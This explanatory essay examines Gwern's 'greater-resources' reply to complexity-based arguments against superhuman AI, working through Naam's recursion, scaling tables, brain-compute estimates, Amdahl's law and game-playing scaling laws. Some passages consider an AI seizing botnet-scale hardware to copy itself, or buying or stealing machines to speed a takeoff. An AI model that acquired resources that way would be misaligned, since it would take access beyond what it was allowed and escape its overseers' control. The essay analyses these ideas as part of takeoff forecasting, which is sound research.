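# Gwern's greater-resources reply to complexity-based limits on artificial intelligence

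## The argument that computational complexity limits AI

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time and memory, grow with the problem's size. For many practical problems, these requirements grow so steeply that no computer can solve instances a few times larger than today's. Some critics of forecasts about superhuman AI use this fact to make an argument known as the complexity objection. They reason that people and machines face the same steep growth, so even a much cleverer machine will get only a little further than a person, and AI cannot outperform humans by a wide margin.

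In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen laid out the argument step by step and disputed most of the steps. One of his answers, the greater-resources reply, is that an AI can use far more computation than a brain and so do better on problems that are equally hard for both.

### How theorists measure difficulty

Complexity theorists write n for the size of the input, such as the number of names to sort or cities to visit. They study asymptotic scaling, which is how the number of steps grows as n increases without limit. Merge sort, a standard method that halves a list, sorts each half and merges the results, takes on the order of n log n steps. A thousand names need about 10,000 steps and a million names about 20 million. A list a thousand times longer therefore takes about two thousand times as many steps, so computers can sort almost any list people give them.

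The phrase "on the order of" leaves out the constant factor, the part of the running time that depends on hardware and implementation. Merge sort has the same asymptotic scaling on two computers even if one is a million times faster. Theorists omit the constant factor to get a result that holds for every machine, so the result doesn't show which machine will finish first.

The travelling salesman problem becomes harder much faster as it grows. The task is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once, given the distances between them. Ten cities allow 181,440 different tours, and twenty allow about 60 million billion. Better exact methods avoid listing every tour, but the known upper bounds on their running time still grow exponentially, roughly doubling with each added city.

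Theorists sort such problems into classes. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. For example, if the question is whether a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists, anyone given such a tour can confirm the answer by adding up its legs, though finding the tour may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of any NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe that none exists, but that belief (written P ≠ NP) is unproved.

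These labels usually describe the worst case, meaning the resources needed for the hardest inputs of a given size. The average case, meaning the resources needed for typical inputs from a stated distribution, can be very different. Quicksort, another sorting method, needs on the order of n² steps on its worst inputs, while merge sort never needs more than on the order of n log n. Programmers often use quicksort anyway because it is usually faster, and it becomes a liability mainly when an adversary can choose the input. The gap is even wider for the travelling salesman problem. Gwern points to an instance of 85,900 cities that researchers have solved, a size at which the worst-case guarantee is useless.

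A bound may also apply to one family of methods but not to the task itself. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs on the order of n log n comparisons, because n items have n! possible orders and each comparison only splits the remaining possibilities in two. Commenters on *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a LessWrong forum post about Gwern's essay, described a method that avoids this bound. To sort a billion whole numbers between 0 and 100, a program can keep 101 counters, one for each value, and run through the list once. It never compares two numbers, so its running time grows only in proportion to n.

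### Naam's square-law argument

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction novelist who taught at Singularity University, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. The post appeared no later than 15 February 2014, when *Are we headed for a Singularity?*, on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, excerpted it. Naam argued against the "hard takeoff", a scenario he traced to a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In that scenario, the first machine more intelligent than humans designs a better one in less time than its own creation took, that one designs a still better one, and the intervals shrink towards zero.

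Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the updated version of the post, replied that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His example was computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s. Solving the Schrödinger equation exactly is intractable for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest, least accurate approximations scale as n². He then supposed, by analogy, that designing intelligence is also an n² problem.

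His model is easy to reconstruct. Let "intelligence" mean the ability to do AI research, and let the work of designing a mind of intelligence x be x². A human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, which takes 4 units of work. The new AI is twice as capable as the team, so it does 8 units in the same time, and 8 units pay for a mind of intelligence √8, or 2.83. The general rule is

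x(next) = √(4x)

and it gives 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, in ever smaller steps. The series closes in on 4, the point at which a mind can design only its equal. These are Naam's own figures in another form: the second AI is about 40% more intelligent than the first, the third is 19% more intelligent than the second, and the whole sequence tops out at a doubling of the first AI's intelligence. "Not a takeoff," he concluded.

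Gwern's essay quotes a different number from an early version of Naam's post, in which the AI can design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". Gwern objects that this makes no sense, since the AI could copy itself and get 100%. He is right, but the number came from an arithmetic error. Under a square law, doubling the available work multiplies the attainable intelligence by √2, which is 1.41. Naam had divided by √2, which gives 0.71. The corrected model has diminishing returns but no decline, so the objection about copying does not apply to it.

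The height of the ceiling depends on the assumption that difficulty grows with the square. Naam did not claim to know the true exponent, and in a follow-up post, which Gwern quotes at length, he allowed that difficulty might rise with the square, the cube or exponentially. A reader, Paul Baumbart, plotted several possibilities, and Naam reported that every curve except the linear one converged. If difficulty grows as x to the power k, the same recursion levels off at 2 to the power k/(k−1) times the intelligence of the original team. The ceiling is 2.83 times for a cubic law, 8 times for k = 1.5 and 2,048 times for k = 1.1. Intelligence can therefore rise enormously even if the recursion converges, and without a measured exponent the model can't be used to determine whether the ceiling is modest or vast.

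The recursion also assumes that every generation starts its design from scratch. If each AI instead builds on the work already done, the work required is only that of the improvement, x(next)² − x². From the same starting point, the series then runs 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72, and keeps rising by about 1.5 per generation without any ceiling. Such steady growth is not an explosion, so Naam's conclusion against a hard takeoff still holds, but the claim that intelligence tops out does not.

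Naam's evidence from industry also fits steady growth better than a ceiling. He observed that Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones, and that the doubling time stayed roughly constant. This growth was far from a hard takeoff, but it did not flatten after one doubling.

Naam explicitly linked the argument to NP-hardness in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with George Dvorsky on the website io9. He argued that exponentially more computing power yields "something like linear progress" on NP-hard problems. Edward Felten saw the same pattern in computer chess, writing on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre. Dvorsky answered Naam that massive parallelism could make up for any shortage of processing power, which is a brief version of the greater-resources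 reply.

In a February 2014 response, William Hertling accepted Naam's case against a hard takeoff and added a practical reason. An AI that fills 10,000 computers would need 1.4 years to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself, at twelve hours of training and testing each. But he still expected a slower transformation. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 a decade later and one a decade after that, and people can copy it onto every machine able to run it. This transformation does not require any single AI to become more intelligent, so Naam's argument about recursive self-improvement does not apply to it.

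### Myhrvold's version

Gwern quotes a passage from *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scientific American published the piece on its blog network in the spring of 2018. Myhrvold asked why digital computers had not made mathematicians obsolete. NASA once employed people to calculate by hand, and a smart watch now adds numbers billions of times faster than any of them. Yet the programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists at NASA far outnumber the human computers of the 1960s. Myhrvold explained that every gain in computing power brings another class of problems within reach, but "only with human help". Because theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, he concluded that people who can push that boundary forward "need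 never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

Gwern replies that Myhrvold's own examples refute him. Myhrvold names chess and Go as the most impressive feats of AI so far, and both games are computationally hard in the same way that was supposed to keep mathematics out of reach. A proof that a problem is hard for every algorithm also gives a human mathematician no advantage over a machine. Myhrvold needs the separate premise that only people can devise the clever methods that make hard problems manageable, and he based that premise on the software of his day, not on a theorem.

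### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern dates his essay to 2014, the year of Naam's posts. It was circulating by the summer of 2016, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed it in its August newsletter (MIRI, 2016). He kept revising it for years. The text gives chess ratings as of 2016, discusses game-playing programs as of 2018 and cites 2021 research on professional Go players' errors. He must have added the reply to Myhrvold later, since Myhrvold's article came out almost two years after the newsletter.

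Neither Naam nor Myhrvold spelled out every link between the difficulty of problems and the future of AI. Gwern filled the gaps and arrived at an argument in eight steps, which run in paraphrase:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve, whether it is a human or an AI, fall into hard complexity classes. Gwern's examples include the travelling salesman problem, theorem proving, training neural networks and playing Go.
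2. Agents can solve tasks in those classes only when the problem is small.
3. If only small problems are solvable, the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward in the real world.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
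7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.
8. The arrival of AIs as intelligent agents will therefore matter little in total.

Gwern grants that the argument is valid but denies that its premises are true. Its conclusion is also stronger than anything Naam defended. Naam thought that machines with human-level reasoning were possible and that their arrival would be "a pretty tremendous thing", but he rejected the idea of a sudden runaway. Refuting the eight-step argument therefore does not necessarily refute his case against a hard takeoff.

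Gwern responds to the claim that most tasks are intractable by arguing that the proofs concern exact, general solutions in the worst case, which agents seldom need. Agents can settle for good average-case performance or for an approximation. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Agents can also change the problem, as a warehouse operator does by putting barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their location. Gwern gives no separate rebuttal to step 2, but the same examples count against it.

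Some readers thought he pushed this too far. The LessWrong post on his essay originally claimed that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about what an AI can do. Commenters objected that the class is a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it describes the average case of an approximation, and the poster withdrew the strong claim. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, another LessWrong post, mostly agrees with Gwern but treats complexity as a "soft limit" that holds in some circumstances.

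Gwern replies to step 4 that small margins often win large prizes, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. He replies to step 5 that advantages compound. He compares the best chess program of 2016, rated 3358 on the Elo scale of playing strength, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882. The program would win about 94% of single games but about 99.8% of five-game matches. He replies to step 7 that software is easy to copy, and that millions or billions of minds running on cheap hardware would transform society even if they were no better than human ones.

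The greater-resources reply disputes step 3, the claim that the best agent's lead must be slight. Gwern argues that asymptotic scaling leaves out the constant factor, so two agents whose running times scale the same way can still differ in speed by orders of magnitude. Better code or specialised chips may let one of them handle inputs several times larger. His suggestion of a quantum computer is a poor illustration because, as a LessWrong commenter noted, such machines promise better scaling on some tasks but with much worse constant factors. An agent can also add processors or run for longer, and Gwern sees no sign that anyone has reached the limit of the computation available on Earth.

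He directs this second point at Naam in particular, writing that Naam's argument "assumes fixed resources". Naam's follow-up post partly supports this. Its curves include any new hardware the AI designs for itself, but exclude the general growth of computing power over time and don't account for an AI that acquires more machines. In the square-law recursion, the fixed budget is the 4 under the root sign, which stays the same however capable the designer becomes.

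## Gwern's reply and the arithmetic of greater resources

Gwern's greater-resources reply is that solvers can differ in power even when the problems they face are equally hard. In an exchange with readers, he summed up the inference he rejects as "AIs can't solve harder problems than humans can, so everyone is equally powerful".

Gwern's reply combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that better code and chips can speed up a method by several orders of magnitude. The second is that a powerful agent can simply use more hardware, as Google and Amazon do with their millions of processor cores. The third is that if an agent can keep adding hardware, Naam had no good reason to hold the budget fixed.

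The efficiency claim has the firmest support. Lipton's *Galactic Algorithms* (2010) gives that name to methods with wonderful asymptotic behaviour that nobody ever uses to compute anything. Gwern cites tests by the computer scientist Donald Knuth in which Fibonacci heaps, a data structure with superior scaling, ran 30 to 60% slower than plain binary heaps on graphs of 128 points. He also cites Kaj Sotala's survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), which reports a larger gap. Performance on one production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. Some of the algorithmic gain may have come from better scaling rather than constant factors. Even so, two planners with identical computers could have differed in speed by a factor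 of tens of thousands.

A thousandfold advantage counts the same in the arithmetic whether it comes from better code or from a thousand machines. Both act as a resource multiplier, R, which is how many times more computation one solver can in effect use than another.

### What a multiplier buys

Garey and Johnson (1979) made the standard comparison in their textbook *Computers and Intractability*. They calculated how the largest problem solvable in one hour would change on a computer 100 or 1,000 times faster. If running time grows as n^k, where n is the problem size, a computer R times faster multiplies the largest solvable size by R^(1/k). If running time grows as b^n, the faster computer only adds log_b(R) to that size. The last column extends their figures to a computer a million times faster.

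| Cost of a problem of size n | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | 10 times larger | 31.6 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 4.6 times larger | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| n⁵ | 2.5 times larger | 4 times larger | 16 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 6.6 items more | 10 items more | 20 items more |
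| 3ⁿ | 4.2 items more | 6.3 items more | 12.6 items more |

Gwern writes that constant-factor gains can double an agent's input size or multiply it by ten, which is too much to dismiss as "slight". That holds in the upper four rows. In the 2ⁿ row, going from 50 items to 100 takes an R of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, which is far more than careful coding can supply. Gwern also suggests that an AI might "only" manage a few dozen doublings, but he doesn't say what would double. If he means computation, 36 doublings allow problems about 260,000 times larger under n² but only 36 more items under 2ⁿ.

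A few extra items matter more when the starting size is small. *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a chapter of a data-structures course, gives an example in which a machine ten times faster lets a program with 2ⁿ running time handle 16 items instead of 13, a gain of nearly a quarter. With the same speedup, a program that already handled 1,000 items would reach only 1,003.

The same multiplier can look far more impressive on a problem of fixed size. Garey and Johnson calculated that a 2ⁿ method running at one step per microsecond needs 366 centuries for 60 items. A machine a million times faster would finish in about 13 days, which makes the method practical for an agent that needs exactly 60 items. Even on the faster machine, an agent that needs 80 items would wait about 383 centuries.

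The base of the exponential matters too. If the computation required grows as 1.01ⁿ, a millionfold advantage adds nearly 1,400 items, compared with about 20 for 2ⁿ. Garey and Johnson warned that a 2ⁿ running time is a worst-case measure, and that some exponential methods, such as the simplex algorithm for linear programming, run quickly in practice. They also called such examples "quite rare" and knew of no way to predict them. A worst-case proof therefore doesn't show that an AI with a million times more computation would be limited to the gains at the bottom of the table, but there is no guarantee that it would do better.

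### How large the multiplier is

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about 47 million times the power a brain uses. As of November 2026, only the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had more capacity, at 1,037 megawatts.

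This is a ratio of power, and power does not convert into computation at a fixed rate. Epoch's *AI data centers updates* put Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts, which is 18% of Colossus 2's power but, by Epoch's estimate, 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less with each watt. Brains do more with each watt than most chips. *More than MACs* (2025) multiplied the number of synapses in the brain by an average firing rate of 0.7 times a second to estimate that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of 170 AI accelerators in a survey fell below the lower figure.

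Comparing computation directly requires an estimate of the brain's computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) drew on four methods and conversations with more than 30 experts. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ and attributes the hundredfold spread in the literature it reviews to the question having "no canonical answer".

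Higher estimates often measure something other than the computation needed to match the brain's performance. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s because it uses each neuron's maximum firing rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, which is over a thousand times the average. Emulation, which means copying the brain's workings and not just its performance, takes even more computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10²⁵ for a model that includes the brain's metabolism. An AI that reaches the same results by other means need not reproduce any of that detail.

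Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. With Carlsmith's central estimate, the data centre's R over one brain is about a million, which corresponds to the last column of the table. Across his plausible range, R runs from 10,000 to 100 million. That uncertainty matters a great deal under n², where the largest solvable problem could grow by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but much less under 2ⁿ, where it would grow by 13 to 27 items.

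R also depends on which resource is scarce. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes, and an H100 has 80 billion bytes of fast memory. A million H100s therefore equal a million brains in arithmetic but only about 80 in memory. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation in which memory was the tighter limit. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the simulation's connections, so his program had to regenerate them at every time step.

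A millionfold advantage in computation does not make a mind a million times more intelligent. The table shows this for any problem where the computation required grows faster than n, and Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create. Epoch AI notes that its figures measure capacity rather than actual use, and that one site may divide its chips among many jobs and users. R also depends on the opponent. Against an organisation of 10,000 people, the same data centre has an R of about 100, even before counting those people's own computers.

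### When more processors stop helping

A million chips amount to an R of a million only if the work can be split a million ways. Sotala raises this limit in his own survey, using a formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, N processors speed it up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose 99% of a task can run in parallel. Then 99 processors make it 50 times faster, 10,000 make it 99 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster, because the remaining 1% still takes the same amount of time. A million processors then give an R of 100, and the gain under n² falls from 1,000 times to 10.

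Sotala adds a qualification from John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that larger problems mostly enlarge the parallel part of the work and leave the serial part unchanged. In a brute-force search for the travelling salesman's best route, for example, any number of machines can each check a different batch of tours. Amdahl's law therefore limits how fast an agent can finish a given task more than how large a task it can take on. The law matters most when each step needs the result of the one before. This is common in AI research, since a designer often has to see the result of one experiment before planning the next.

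Sotala lists serial and parallel power as separate hardware advantages. Greater serial power, meaning faster execution of successive steps, would let a digital mind think faster than people, which he expects to be especially noticeable in time-critical decisions. A mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking each year. Greater parallel power might not make a mind quicker, but Sotala expects it to act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. People hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at a time, according to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

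A digital mind can be copied onto spare hardware. Sotala notes that a person takes two or three decades to become productive, while a digital mind can start work as soon as there is a machine to run it. He estimated that a mind needing 10¹³ FLOP/s could make 12,000 copies of itself by taking over as many computers as the largest known botnets had, if each computer were a hundred times more powerful than those of 2012. The number falls to about 120 if each mind needs Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also uses as its unit for counting possible minds.

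Copies of an AI are subject to Amdahl's law, like other parallel hardware. Twelve thousand copies can test 12,000 conjectures at once, but they can't finish a single step-by-step derivation 12,000 times faster. Gwern's own argument from copying rests on the number of copies and doesn't require AIs to solve larger problems.

### Naam's recursion with a larger budget

Greater resources change Naam's model of self-improvement in a way that is easy to calculate. His square-law series levels off at 4 times the intelligence of the original team. With R times the computation in every generation, the rule becomes

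x(next) = √(4Rx)

and the ceiling rises to 4R. A thousandfold multiplier moves it from 4 to 4,000.

Extra resources help much less when difficulty grows exponentially. If designing a mind of intelligence x takes 2 to the power x units of work, and the team again has just enough resources to design a mind of intelligence 2, the rule is x(next) = 2 + log₂R + log₂x. Without extra resources (R = 1), this series also levels off at 4. Multiplying resources by a thousand raises that limit only to about 16, and multiplying them by a million raises it to about 27.

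Gwern's stronger objection is that the computing budget need not stay fixed at any level. He points out that the curve showing shrinking gains from a constant amount of computation also shows that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, which an agent can keep supplying by adding hardware. Suppose resources grow by a factor of g with each generation. Under the square law, intelligence eventually grows by a factor of g per generation too. If the computation required rises exponentially with intelligence, intelligence grows roughly in a straight line, by about log₂g per generation. With g = 2, the tenth mind has an intelligence of 1,024 in the first case and about 15 in the second.

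| Resources | Work grows as x² | Work grows as 2ˣ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Levels off at 4 | Levels off at 4 |
| 1,000 times more, once | Levels off at 4,000 | Levels off at about 16 |
| Doubling each generation | Doubles each generation | Gains about 1 each generation |
| In proportion to intelligence | Doubles each generation | Levels off at 8 |

Both results in the third row depend on the growth in resources. With g = 1, both series stop at 4. Self-improvement amplifies the growth under the square law, where a human team that had the same doubling resources but never got smarter would improve its designs by only 41% a generation. When the resources needed grow exponentially, self-improvement adds almost nothing, and the human team would do nearly as well.

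The last row is closer to what Gwern has in mind. He notes that humans gained control of a large share of the biosphere's energy through their intelligence, so a more intelligent AI might likewise acquire more hardware. If resources rise in proportion to intelligence, Naam's square-law ceiling disappears. Complexity theory can't tell us whether they would, because that depends on markets, factories and security.

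The recursion counts generations, so it doesn't show how many months a takeoff would last. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes feedback loops that take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, and others that take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's chip-making technology. Recent models of self-improvement multiply computation by efficiency to get the total supply of AI labour, and often hold computation constant on the assumption that efficiency will grow much faster. On the same grounds, Naam's fixed budget is a reasonable approximation if the takeoff lasts days, unless the AI can buy or steal existing machines, but it is a poor one if the takeoff lasts years. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If each generation of AI also took seven months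 and could use the largest site, g would be 2.

That growth must stop somewhere. Sotala cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter could perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵, R could reach 10²⁵. Even then, exponential cost would limit Naam's series to about 92 times the intelligence of the original team. Naam defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so such a mind would do the work of 92 teams. This would fall far short of a runaway, but it would be hard to call such a mind only slightly ahead of people.

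### The argument from neuron counts

Gwern uses animal brains to argue that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences. A fly has about 250,000 neurons and a mouse 71 million, yet few people would call the mouse 284 times as intelligent. A cat has 760 million, eleven times as many as the mouse, but does not seem eleven times better at outwitting it. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as the cat. Gwern infers that each added neuron contributed less than the one before. Humans nevertheless took over the planet, drove other species to extinction and went to the Moon.

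The argument works as a counterexample. The complexity objection depends on small gains in ability having small effects, but in this lineage the effects were vast even though further gains in ability required steeply increasing resources. Studies Sotala cites also found that brain size correlates with cognitive ability within rats, within humans and across primates, so extra neurons probably did contribute.

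The argument is little help in predicting how much the next multiplier will add. Gwern has no scale for measuring the intelligence of a fly or a cat, so the diminishing returns are an impression rather than a measurement. Multiplying an agent's resources by 113 would let it handle problems about eleven times larger if the problems of animal life take n² steps for n items, but only about seven items larger if they take 2ⁿ. The human record is compatible with either, since its large effects may have come from a large gain or a small one.

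Neuron counts also leave out much of what separates humans from cats. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, three times the human number, but have not remade the Earth as humans have. Gwern attributes this to the demands of their enormous bodies, which implies that the raw count is not what matters. And people had brains of roughly the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities. The later changes came from language, accumulated knowledge and growing populations, with hardly any change in the brain itself.

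## What extra computing power has bought on hard problems

Unlike Gwern's comparison of animal brains, chess has a numerical scale of ability. Elo ratings predict how players will score against one another, and chess programs have had them for decades. In a January 2018 post on Princeton CITP's blog, the computer scientist Edward Felten used these ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion. Since the 1980s, the hardware and algorithms behind chess programs had both improved exponentially, but the programs' ratings had risen almost linearly, by about 50 points a year.

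Felten asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. Suppose that a machine's skill as a designer grows only as the logarithm of its intelligence, I. The rate of improvement is then

dI/dt = k log I

where k is a constant. After a time T, intelligence has grown roughly as T log T, which Felten called "barely more than linear". He did not claim to know that machine design has such logarithmic returns. He found it very plausible, and he thought that anyone who predicts an explosion has to show otherwise.

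### The dispute over Elo

Some readers objected that an Elo rating is itself a logarithm. A lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

Felten accepted the mathematics in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He described an alternative rating, "ExpElo", which makes the same predictions from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. He still thought Elo was the more natural measure, because chess officials chose it and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. A commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that results only put players in order, and that any numbers attached to the order are arbitrary. Liedes's argument is stronger, because the way chess officials rate and group players is not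 evidence of how much faster a better designer would improve machines.

Felten's model depends heavily on the choice of scale. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compiled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computation went with 242 more Elo points. That multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so the odds grow as computation to the power 0.6. If design skill follows this power instead of a logarithm, intelligence grows roughly as T to the power 2.5, which is much faster than Felten's curve but still not an explosion. If the power is above 1, intelligence in the same equation becomes infinite in a finite time. We can't tell from the chess record which of these curves describes machine design.

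Gwern used Elo for a different purpose, to show how a lead on each game adds up. Komodo, the 2016 engine in his example, was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, so its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94

per game. His figure of 99.8% for a five-game match treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game. But an expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is not a probability of winning. A score of 0.94 could mean 94 wins and 6 losses in a hundred games, or 88 wins and 12 draws. In the second case Carlsen never wins a game, and Komodo fails to win the match only if all five games are drawn, about once in 40,000 matches. Allowing for draws therefore strengthens Gwern's point.

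The 476-point gap is only approximate, because Elo is a relative scale and engines are rated mainly on games against other engines. Taken at face value, the gap corresponds to about 93 times more computation at the average rate that Thompson and colleagues found, which would be enough to reduce the best human player in history to 6% of the points.

Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can improve on perfect play. Princeton CITP reports an estimate by the computer scientist Ken Regan that a perfect player would be rated around 3600. Such a player would score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. Regan's estimate is based on error rates. A program that makes one mistake in every two games should at least draw the other game, which earns it 25% of the points against a perfect opponent and puts it no more than 200 points behind. Felten guessed that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program,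 was already near 3500, and he expected ratings to flatten within a few years. More computation stops helping once play is perfect, so flattening at that level would not be evidence that complexity held the programs back.

### Larger boards and stronger play

Results from ordinary chess and Go provide little evidence about asymptotic scaling. A critic in a Hacker News thread on Gwern's essay noted that the proofs of these games' difficulty apply only to boards that can grow without limit. Go on the usual 19×19 board is a finite problem, so complexity classes do not apply to it. This weakens Gwern's use of Go as a hard problem that machines have mastered, but it also means that nobody could have used those proofs to predict that machines would fail at Go.

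The critic preferred to look at measured performance, and concluded that it "scales with log of data or computation". The comment links to the critic's own May 2020 post on furidamu.org, the blog of Julian Schrittwieser. Schrittwieser also published *MuZero Intuition* (2020) there, a guide to a game-playing system he helped to build at DeepMind. PPC Land's *ai researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that an analysis he published in September 2025, when he was at Anthropic, showed continued exponential improvement in AI. This can be consistent with his earlier conclusion. If performance follows the logarithm of computation, and computation grows exponentially, performance rises linearly over time. The same progress looks exponential on another scale, as Elo and ExpElo show.

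Jones (2021) avoided the problem of the fixed board by varying its size in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, played them against one another, and set the rating scale using a program that plays these boards perfectly.

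Ten times more training computation added about 500 Elo points in the range between random and perfect play, whatever the size of the board. An agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. But the computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column.

These two results explain much of the disagreement between Gwern and his opponents. Ten times more computation extends perfect play to a board only about one step larger, which looks like the slight lead described in the complexity objection. If the sevenfold rule holds beyond the boards Jones tested, a million times more computation extends perfect play from a 9×9 board to about 16×16, much like the gains in the exponential rows of the earlier table. But when two players compete on a board of the same size and neither is yet perfect, the one with ten times more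 computation wins about 95% of the games. A small gain in the size of problem an agent can solve may therefore accompany a very large advantage over a rival.

Jones noticed that a simple game gives the same two-thirds win rate. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the other wins two times out of three. He suggested that Hex might work similarly, with each agent choosing from a pool of strategies as large as its computation allows, though he admitted that the match could be a coincidence.

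Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) restates their curves as power laws in playing strength, a formal version of the Elo reply. Neumann and Gros also found that DeepMind's Go and chess programs fell well short of the best curve predicted from the small games. If the law carries over to those larger games, networks up to a hundred times bigger would have played better for the same training time. Playing strength can therefore depend as much on how an agent divides its computation as on the total amount.

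### What longer reasoning costs

Jones also found that an agent given ten times more training needed only about a fifteenth of the search during play to play equally well. Language models now make a similar trade. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was announced in September 2024. Such models learn by trial and error to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose steadily as the model did more computation per question.

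Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that such charts make progress seem to need less computation than it does. Each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation by a fixed factor, so a straight line means that every further percentage point takes more computation than the last. On o1's chart, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with about a hundred times more computation.

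A rising line of this kind doesn't even show that a model reasons well, because brute force can produce one too. Ord compared it with a 2024 experiment, *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem, kept the best answer, and got nearly straight lines on the same kind of chart. He guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but the published data weren't enough to tell. He wanted developers to show a steeper line or a higher plateau. His example of a steeper line is alpha-beta pruning, an old improvement in game-playing programs that skips moves that cannot affect the result. It halves the exponent in the amount of computation the search needs, so a program can look up to twice as far ahead with the same computation.

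Costs were highest on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% in December 2024, against 32% for the best version of o1, but Ord calculated that o3 had used over a thousand times more computation than the cheapest o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord (2025) noted in April that the estimate for a cheaper version of o3 had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, which implied about $30,000 per puzzle for the expensive version.

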